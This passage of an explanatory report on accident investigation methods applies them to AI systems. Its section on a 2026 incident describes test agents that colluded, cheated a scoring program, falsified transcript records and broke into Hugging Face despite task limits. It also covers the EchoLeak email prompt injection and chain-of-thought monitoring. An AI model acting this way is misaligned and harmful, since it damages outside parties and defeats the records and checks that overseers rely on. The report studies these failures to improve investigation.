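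The investigator should also check whether the controller could have acted on correct information. In Tempe, a warning when the software registered the emergency would have given the operator 1.2 seconds to respond, so it would have helped only if the operator could brake harder than the software or steer away in that time.

### Normalisation of deviance

Operators sometimes get the right signal but have learned to ignore it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. She called this process *normalisation of deviance*, in which an organisation accepts a degraded state as normal because it has had no immediate visible consequences. Kroll and colleagues recount that a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets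 were designed, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

The Therac-25 operator had similarly grown used to her machine's harmless pauses. Uber's managers had caught multiple vehicle operators using their phones before the fatal crash.

A run of good outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. If a car had a one in 25 chance of crashing on each trip, it would still have a 5% chance of making 73 trips in a row without a crash. People who have watched a system work 73 times are unlikely to think its risk could be that high.

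To find out whether a deviation had become normal, investigators can collect earlier examples of it, including the ones that ended well. They can also check records of changes to alarm thresholds. If staff have raised a threshold three times because the alarm was a nuisance, investigators should ask what evidence the staff had each time that the alarms were false. Interviews help too, especially with new staff who still find the practice odd.

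Kroll and colleagues recommend giving critics a formal role, with access to information, protection from retaliation and a real say in decisions. They warn that appointing a dissenter without these provisions may create only the appearance of scrutiny. In experiments on teams, an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw the dissent as a formality.

### Hindsight bias

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, and this changes how they judge people who acted without knowing it. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Appicharla adds that people are unaware of how much the outcome influences them. He distinguishes this *hindsight bias* from *outcome bias*, in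 which people judge the quality of a decision by its result, and so regret a sound decision that turned out badly through bad luck.

Warnings are particularly misleading in hindsight. Suppose a company releases 1,000 updates, of which 10 cause serious harm. Before release, testers express unease about 9 of the 10 harmful updates, but also about 297 of the 990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
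|---|---|---|---|
| Testers uneasy | 9 | 297 | 306 |
| Testers not uneasy | 1 | 693 | 694 |

A reviewer who examines only the harmful updates will find a warning in nine out of ten and may conclude that managers were reckless. But the managers had to decide what to do about 306 warnings, and only nine of them, about 3%, were followed by serious harm. That may still have been good reason to investigate, if checking took little effort and the possible harm was severe. The reviewer has to judge the managers' policy for all 306 warnings.

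Reviewers can guard against hindsight bias in several ways. They can write down what each person could see, minute by minute, before adding what was really happening. They can give the same information, without the outcome, to people who do the same job and ask what they would have done. If most of them would have done the same, disciplining or retraining one person won't prevent the next accident. Reviewers can also search a draft for "should have" and, for each use, require the writer to name the information that was available at the time.

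These precautions reduce the bias but cannot remove it, because a colleague who reads a file prepared for an accident review will guess that something went wrong. Investigators can reduce the bias further by mixing in files from uneventful days.

Appicharla thinks that Leveson overemphasises hindsight bias at the expense of other biases. He has a point, because a reviewer who is anxious to be fair can also excuse too much. Uber's managers, for instance, could have known about the phones without hindsight.

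### Use on AI systems

Walsh and Schulker (2025), of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, analysed 100 cases from the AI Incident Database in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. They sorted the harm into seven kinds of loss and traced it to 14 hazards. Deaths and injuries came mostly from systems that move, such as cars, and often from a failure to keep a safe distance. Losses of freedom, income or benefits came mostly from systems that support decisions about people. The losses and hazards were not specific to AI, but the researchers think the unsafe actions behind them and the remedies may be.

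They then used CAST on the program that predicted health costs. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk were enrolled automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. The control structure contained administrators, machine-learning engineers, the program, doctors and patients. Walsh and Schulker gave each controller a safety responsibility, a role in the loss, and reasons for what it did:

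- Administrators approved a program that they could not see into.
- Engineers chose cost as the proxy because they had limited awareness of its medical and social context.
- Doctors trusted the program, and may have shared its bias when they assigned patients themselves.

The main flaw in the structure was that doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback on how the program performed in use. Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. The idea is good, but a single average would hide the bias. A hospital would have to compare Black and White patients with similar scores, as the researchers who discovered the bias did.

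Their other proposals include predicting a measure of health instead of cost, bringing more kinds of expertise into design, publishing anonymised results, and changing how doctors and the program share decisions. They also note that a doctor's review would help only if the doctor did not have the same bias. Their claim that the engineers had no better measure of medical need is less convincing, because they recommend predicting the number of chronic conditions, which the original study had already counted. An investigator who could interview the engineers would want to know whether the data was missing or nobody had thought to use it.

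Dobbe applies the process model to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk-scoring system helped select whom to investigate. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. In Dobbe's account, none of the four conditions for control was met. The system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguard against one. He argues that if designers had included families' finances and health in the process they were modelling, they would have seen the need for a proper way to challenge an accusation. The example is a short illustration rather than a full CAST, and Dobbe wrote it while the scandal was still under investigation.

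Kroll and colleagues argue more generally that safe components do not make a safe system. A language model may do well on tests of bias and harmful content and still contribute to harm once a hospital connects it to patient records and asks a nurse to catch its mistakes. Developers who test only the model will not see this harm. Kroll and colleagues also doubt that organisations can install a safety culture as they would software, which is a useful caution for reviewers considering that recommendation.

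### How the methods compare

Stanton and colleagues rated their eight methods on four sets of criteria and recommended AcciMap with its map of actors. Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six of Rasmussen's levels, from equipment to government. AcciMap accounted for six of Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents happen, while most of the others accounted for five and FRAM for three. The researchers considered AcciMap quick to apply and easy to learn. They listed the time and knowledge needed to draw a control structure among CAST's weaknesses.

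There are good reasons to be careful with this ranking. Two of the four sets of criteria come from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap, and Stanton and colleagues concede that AcciMap's good result on his principles is perhaps unsurprising. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) also shows that the ratings were expert judgements. The researchers did not time separate teams or count how often they agreed. Stanton and colleagues report that earlier comparisons in outdoor recreation, defence, rail and road freight also favoured AcciMap, but members of the same group wrote some of them.

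A more basic gap is that Stanton and colleagues found little or no information on the *reliability* of most of the methods, meaning whether different analysts reach the same result, or on their *validity*, meaning whether analysts find the real causes. AcciMap is a particular concern because it has no standard categories and lets the analyst choose which actors to include. Researchers have since added categories for some uses, such as lorry crashes. These should make results more consistent, but analysts can agree on a category and still be wrong about the cause.

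An organisation could test reliability cheaply by giving two teams the same file and comparing their lists of factors and, more importantly, their recommendations. If one team recommends a new alarm and the other recommends a new law, managers should know that before acting on either recommendation.

### Language models as drafters

Fowler and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT 3.5 could draft both kinds of analysis. They chose the case of British Airways flight 5390, which lost a cockpit windscreen in 1990 because maintenance staff had used the wrong bolts. The accident itself did not involve AI.

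The researchers divided CAST into nine steps and gave the model a prompt for each. They accepted its answer unchanged for one step, the safety constraints, supplemented it for seven others, and drew the control structure themselves. The model's first control structure included only maintenance technicians and their procedures. When the researchers asked it to go further, it added the airline's quality control and the aviation authority but left out air traffic control. On its third attempt, it put air traffic control under the command of the flight crew. It also got a part number wrong.

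The model's text for the AcciMap needed no correction, but its diagrams were too shallow to use. The researchers asked for the AcciMap after the CAST in the same conversation, so the earlier answers may have helped.

Even among the accepted answers, most of the model's 13 "constraints" are remedies, such as refresher training, inspection checklists and regular audits. A constraint would state what must be true of the aircraft, for instance that its windscreen must stay in place under cabin pressure. Investigators could then ask which controls were supposed to ensure that. Investigators who start from familiar remedies can easily end up just recommending those.

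ChatGPT 3.5 was already old when the study appeared, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do. A newer model would also need a harder test than flight 5390. The official report came out in 1992 and the accident is widely discussed online, so a model could repeat the investigators' conclusions without analysing anything. A better trial would use an unpublished investigation and compare the model's draft with one from a team that had not seen the model's version.

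### Objections to the models

#### There is no rule for when to stop

Any cause has earlier causes, so a map with 19 actors could be extended to 40. Fowler and colleagues give the example of flight 5390, where the official investigators stopped below the level of central government, while other researchers went on to include privatisation and the economic liberalism of the period. The objection that the Five Whys stops at an arbitrary number could also be made about these maps.

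STAMP offers a partial answer. Dobbe recommends drawing the boundary to include the conditions that designers have some control over, and assigning the rest to the surrounding institutions. By that rule, an investigation can stop when going further would not identify anyone who could change something. A hospital's review might stop at the supplier's contract, while a parliamentary inquiry into the same failure could go on to the law. One risk is that an organisation investigating itself may decide too quickly that the next cause is beyond its control.

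#### Responsibility becomes diluted

If 39 decisions contributed to a death, each decision-maker can point to the others, which Kroll and colleagues call the problem of many hands. Appicharla notes that some researchers, including Reason, have objected to an excessive focus on higher-level factors and recommend a balance between managers' failures and those of front-line staff.

The opposite danger is putting too much blame on one person. Prosecutors charged the Tempe operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues describe her as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

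A well-made CAST analysis should make responsibility clearer, because it lists what each controller was supposed to do. The table for Tempe identifies people who could have reviewed the recordings and those who could have asked for a risk assessment. It does not show how much blame each deserves, which investigators should leave to courts and employers. An AcciMap is more open to the objection if its boxes contain phrases like "lack of standards" without naming who could have written the standards.

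#### Nobody has shown that the models prevent more accidents

The most serious of the three objections is that the case for these models rests mainly on worked examples, in which analysts find factors that a simpler method missed. Finding more factors is an improvement only if they are real and somebody acts on them.

Direct proof that a better method of investigation reduces accidents would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a type of accident affects 5% of organisations a year, and a better method would halve that. Researchers would need about 900 organisations using each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year by the usual statistical standard. Few industries are that large, and organisations that adopt a demanding method probably differ in other ways too.

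This difficulty explains why the evidence is missing. Until there is better evidence, investigators should choose a method based on the question they need to answer. A team with a week to investigate a simple equipment fault may need only a fault tree. CAST is worth the extra time when operators acted on a wrong reading, because it requires investigators to find out who relied on that reading and why. An AcciMap suits a body that can address recommendations to a whole industry.

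## Investigating AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by acting on other systems. It may browse websites, run code, send email or spend money, sometimes for hours without anyone checking its steps. In STAMP, it would count as another controller. After an agent causes harm, investigators often have far more to read than they would after a car crash, but most of it comes from the system they are investigating.

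### What an agent leaves behind

The main record is the *transcript*, which contains the model's input and output text. It includes *tool calls*, which are the agent's requests to other programs, and their results. It often includes *stated reasoning*, also called a chain of thought, which is the steps the model writes out before it acts. Investigators also need a list of the agent's permissions, because an agent that could only read a file can't have deleted it.

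The systems the agent contacted keep their own records. If a transcript shows one payment and the bank shows two, either the logging failed or the agent did something the transcript leaves out. The bank's record is the better guide, because neither the agent nor its developer produced it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) classifies the possible causes of an agent's failure and matches them to the records investigators need.

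| | What may have gone wrong | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, or the *scaffolding* (code that connects the model to its tools) | System documentation, change logs, logs from each part of the scaffolding |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, or the information the agent received | Users' prompts, web pages and other inputs, tool versions, access rights, error messages |
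| Cognitive errors | Observing, understanding, deciding, or carrying out an action | Stated reasoning, responses and actions |

System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent, so one of them can cause a whole class of incidents, while contextual factors are specific to a particular use. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to classify observable behaviour, and do not assume that agents have human-like minds. Similarly, words like "believed" and "wanted" in reports about agents are shorthand for what the agents wrote and did.

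The paper applies this framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. The system factors included scaffolding that didn't stop the malicious text from coming in or the confidential data from going out. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read.

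The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, an error of understanding, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway, an error of decision. Developers might fix the first by marking outside text more clearly, but that would do little about the second. Public information does not show which error occurred. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the stated reasoning, and the change logs for Microsoft's fix.

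Such records may be deleted before anyone asks for them. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for nothing to be stored. Thirty days can be too short for silent failures. Anthropic took longer than that to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

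### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 made contact with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards switched off for the test.

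#### Who reviewed it, and with what access

Two reviews appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July and draws on the company's own systems and staff. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first public statement that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks.

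The other review is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but extended it to six days over three visits. The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts with stated reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query or replay the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

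OpenAI chose the reviewers' first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set favoured agents that had taken part in it. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The reviewers drew 100 messages at random, looked for the author of each among the transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the set left out those that never used the board. It therefore can't show what distinguished the agents that joined from the many that did not.

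OpenAI also chose which dates the reviewers could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover earlier episodes in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The company could remove any non-public information from the published review, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The reviewers say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

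A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy posted on the LessWrong forum, criticised OpenAI for these terms and called for NTSB-level access and editorial independence. The comparison is apt because the NTSB also relies on a manufacturer's engineers but does not let the manufacturer decide which dates it may examine or what it may publish.

#### Alarms that staff did not connect

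OpenAI's monitoring was not silent. As at Tyler, it produced signals that people took for a lesser problem.

| What the agents did | Date in 2026 | When someone noticed | Who noticed | What OpenAI's monitoring had shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another during training | 12 May | About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI | No alert that OpenAI reports |
| Took control of a shared internal service | 26 June | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Unusual network activity, then an alert after the service failed |
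| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | Hugging Face's anomaly detection, then OpenAI's responders | Nothing that staff linked to Hugging Face before 20 July |
| Took control of the rebuilt service | 13 July | 19 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Unusual account activity |

On 27 June responders traced the network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the service failed on 4 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

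According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point or understand its significance. Some of their responders had known about it for more than a week. In CAST terms, the feedback existed but did not reach the controllers who could have kept the tests switched off.

OpenAI does not fully explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have expected some alarming activity even from a test that was going well, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' stated reasoning, but it had used them mainly on its employees' coding agents and not on research. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but engineers revised that monitor after the incident, when they already knew what it had to catch.

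OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios says in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face noticed the attack independently. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted anomaly detection. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The main intrusion began on a Saturday, so the weekend may have slowed the company's response.

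Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's responders discovered the connection on 20 July, when they followed up the previous day's alert and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were involved, and it needed another company's records to confirm it.

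#### What the reviews say about causes

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments.

Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever answered correctly. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the full set (198 of 898) but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

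The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve by the permitted method. If that is right, models must have produced correct answers to at least 70 of those tasks in some other way. A reviewer who saw only the scores would have counted those answers as successes.

Within hours, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had found a general way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. According to the reviews, the agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained an answer, and their efforts to fool it led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI had no such check. If the agents had just submitted their answers, they could have passed and might never have attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would then have seen good scores, and the cheating could have remained a silent failure.

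In Ezell and colleagues' framework, the tasks and messages are contextual factors, and the training is a system factor. The cognitive error was mainly a decision error. The instructions told agents to use only a specified flaw in a specified target, and many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

After the incident, OpenAI tested one possible remedy for that error by measuring how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products. The result is preliminary, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the prompt and the software because it changes both together. Still, it suggests that the test's sparse set-up contributed to the breach.

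The explanation that training caused the behaviour is plausible but less well tested. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards after going outside the limits of their tasks. In one training run it reviewed, serious unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. As with the sycophantic update, a proper test would mean training a comparable model without those rewards.

No outsider has checked this part of the account, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

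The framework has no obvious place for the people who let the test continue. Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records to the evidence, including records of oversight structures and how staff escalate problems. In this case, those records might explain more about the missed detection than many more transcripts would.

#### Whether the transcripts are accurate

The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions, mainly to deceive the scoring program. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, that contained false records of commands or results. All the false records they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

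Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one the reviewers received. Neither review resolves this. Investigators could compare the disputed entries with network logs or with Hugging Face's records, which the agents would have had to alter separately.

The transcripts also had ordinary gaps. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the times of individual actions. The reviewers therefore estimated these times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

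### Stated reasoning as testimony

The reviews also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

The reviewers took 100 agents that had joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked and had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives in their transcripts. An agent could have several motives.

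| Motive found in the transcript | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When Sol had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart because an agent could seek the record of an earlier attempt either for its solution or for what it revealed about scoring. If more than a quarter of the 60 belonged with the 30, solutions or earlier attempts would be the more common motive.

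The agents' conduct is better evidence, and it favours the view of Wijk and colleagues. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, and many had concluded that no legitimate solution existed, so a stolen solution would have been of limited use to them. They also downloaded a private dataset for CyberGym, a related benchmark, but that fits either explanation.

#### How far to trust it

Stated reasoning has some of the qualities of a good witness statement. The agents wrote it at the time, apparently without a human reader in mind, and in it they admitted they were breaking the rules. Agents that worked hard to falsify their actions showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning.

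The reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its action, as Ezell and colleagues point out, citing work by Turpin and colleagues from 2023. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but does not appear in the written reasoning, the reasoning is missing a real cause of the answer.

Training can make a model's stated reasoning less reliable. Ezell and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating before they cheated. When researchers strongly penalised reasoning about cheating, models could learn to hide their misbehaviour. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on stated reasoning. If it succeeded here, these transcripts deserve more trust than those of a model that has learned to write acceptable reasoning. An investigator therefore needs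 to know how a developer trained a model before deciding how much weight to give its stated reasoning.

What agents write in their reasoning is also stronger evidence than what they leave out. When hundreds of transcripts mention the scoring program and the agents then go looking for it, the scoring program probably influenced what they did. The reviewers' scans found little reasoning about deceiving humans, but that does not rule out deception that the agents never wrote about or that the scans missed. The scans also found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct. None of those agents did, and that finding is firmer because it concerns their actions rather than their reasoning.

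#### Asking for an explanation afterwards

An explanation that investigators request later is weaker evidence than reasoning recorded at the time. The Therac-25 operator at Tyler remembered what she had typed and could type it again, but a language model generally has no memory of an earlier run beyond the text someone gives it. If an investigator shows it the transcript and asks why it acted as it did, it composes a plausible account from evidence the investigator already has. The wording of the question can influence the answer, and the developer may have changed the model since the run.

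Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem when they used Sol to interpret other agents' transcripts. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers had another Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. They relied on it because six days was far too little time for people to read the transcripts.

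A model's later explanation of its action can still suggest something to test. If the explanation is that an instruction was ambiguous, investigators can reword the instruction and replay the task. The result is evidence about the cause even if the explanation was a guess.

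## Checking that the repair worked

Once investigators know why people came to harm, they turn their findings into recommendations. Each recommendation names who should change what, and should be specific enough that somebody can later check whether the change reduced the harm. One accident can lead to several recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman gives the example of the NTSB asking a carmaker to improve its engineering, a regulator its rules and a fleet operator its working practices. The board then tracks whether each has given an acceptable response.

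### Why some remedies rank above others

Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people doing the right thing every time. Their first choice is to remove the hazard or keep people away from it, followed by redesigning a control so that a mistake does no harm, then warnings, and finally new rules and training.

The two Therac machines provide some of the best evidence for this ranking. Both had the same software error, but the older machine's hardware circuits made the error harmless. Uber's rule against phone use is an example from the bottom of the ranking, since retraining and dismissals failed to enforce it.

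But these are individual accidents, and when a warning prevents an accident, there is nothing to investigate. A fair test would have to compare many similar sites that received different remedies. The ranking also doesn't account for quality, and a redesign that corrects the wrong fault may achieve less than a good warning. Removing one hazard can also increase another. If driverless taxis stay off the road during school hours, some of their passengers will ride with human drivers, who also break traffic laws.

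### Waymo and Austin's school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Austin ISD's bus drivers never reported a problem with Waymo's driverless taxis. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district checked its footage only after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. It found 19 violations between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November (dates from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had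 just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The Atlanta incident also led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo was already looking into the problem. According to its recall report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's own field monitoring found the first known event, which occurred on 22 September. In October engineers traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August. Waymo's cars had long included features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

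Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. When it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, they all had the new software already, so the recall formally recorded the November repair without changing the vehicles further.

Austin ISD already doubted that the repair had worked. Its lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five violations had occurred since Waymo's assurance on 5 November that software updates were in place. They demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply. Waymo declined, telling the district that it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

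Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district supposed. The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the fix may have worked.

Later incidents are harder to explain this way. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, and on 23 January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the 12 January incident.

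At about 7:55 that morning, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars on request: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

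The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or why the car acted on the answer with the stop arms in plain view. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the board has published only the order of events.

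### A repaired part and a remaining hazard

Waymo's November fix was supposed to stop a car from driving on just because it seemed to be in a bus's way. On 12 January the car waited and asked for help, but it received a wrong answer and moved past a bus as children boarded. The hazard was the same but had a different cause, so a reviewer who tested only for the old fault could correctly report that it was fixed and still miss the hazard.

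Earlier signs had pointed to a second cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had recorded 19 violations since August. The faulty release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May. The recall also describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on, whereas Austin's transport director said that some had not stopped at all.

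Waymo may have failed to match some citations to its records, and without dates for the Atlanta cases nobody can tell how many came before the release. But a proposed cause should account for every known incident, and reviewers need to explain any that it doesn't before they declare the problem fixed.

The ranking of remedies helps in choosing what to do about the rest:

| Kind of remedy | Example for Austin | What could still go wrong |
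|---|---|---|
| Remove the exposure | Keep cars away from school buses at loading times | Buses run late or change route |
| Redesign the control | Make the car wait while it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers | The car fails to detect the arm |
| Add a check | Require two agents to agree before the car moves | Both see the same poor image |
| Train or warn | Retrain agents | An agent makes a mistake anyway |

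Retraining the agent is the obvious response to the incident, but probably the weakest. Under the redesign, a car might wait indefinitely beside a broken-down bus with its stop arm out, so someone would need a way to override the car.

Some of Waymo's cars could drive into standing water on faster roads. In 2026 the company restricted where and when they operated while it developed a remedy, according to the recall acknowledgement (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo could have restricted its cars around school buses in the same way until it understood the remaining incidents.

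### How long a quiet period has to be

Suppose that a repair goes in and two weeks pass without an incident. If incidents occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in *t* weeks is

e^(−*rate* × *t*).

The district's letter put the rate at 1.5 violations a week. Two clean weeks therefore have a chance of e^(−3), or 5%, even if the repair did nothing at all. Four clean weeks have a chance of e^(−6), or 0.25%. Ruling out a useless repair is easier than showing that a repair is good:

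| Weeks without an incident | Chance if nothing improved | Chance if the rate halved | Chance if the rate fell by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 5% | 55% |
| 8 | 0.0006% | 0.25% | 30% |
| 20 | Almost none | Almost none | 5% |

After four weeks without an incident, the company can be fairly confident that the repair helped, but a repair that only halved the incident rate would still be followed by four such weeks one time in 20. After *n* weeks without an incident, investigators can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* incidents a week.

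Both assumptions can fail. The same car may meet the same bus several mornings in a row, so incidents can cluster. If they always came in pairs, there would be only 0.75 pairs a week, and the chance of two clean weeks would rise from 5% to 22%.

The number of opportunities for failure also changes, as Austin's figures show. The district's count rose from 19 to 24 in about eight weeks, when the old rate would have produced 12 new violations. At the old rate, the chance of five or fewer is about 2%. That would be good evidence of improvement if schools had been open throughout, but those weeks included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. If schools were closed for three of the weeks, the old rate would have produced only 7.5 violations, and the chance of five or fewer rises to 24%. Reviewers should count school days or, better still, encounters with stopped buses.

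Investigators also have to wait for the footage, since a week can look free of violations only because nobody has watched the video yet. Between 18 and 20 November, the district learned of three more violations, all of which had happened by 14 November.

### What the regulators have found so far

The NTSB's investigation continued through 2026. In the spring it added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

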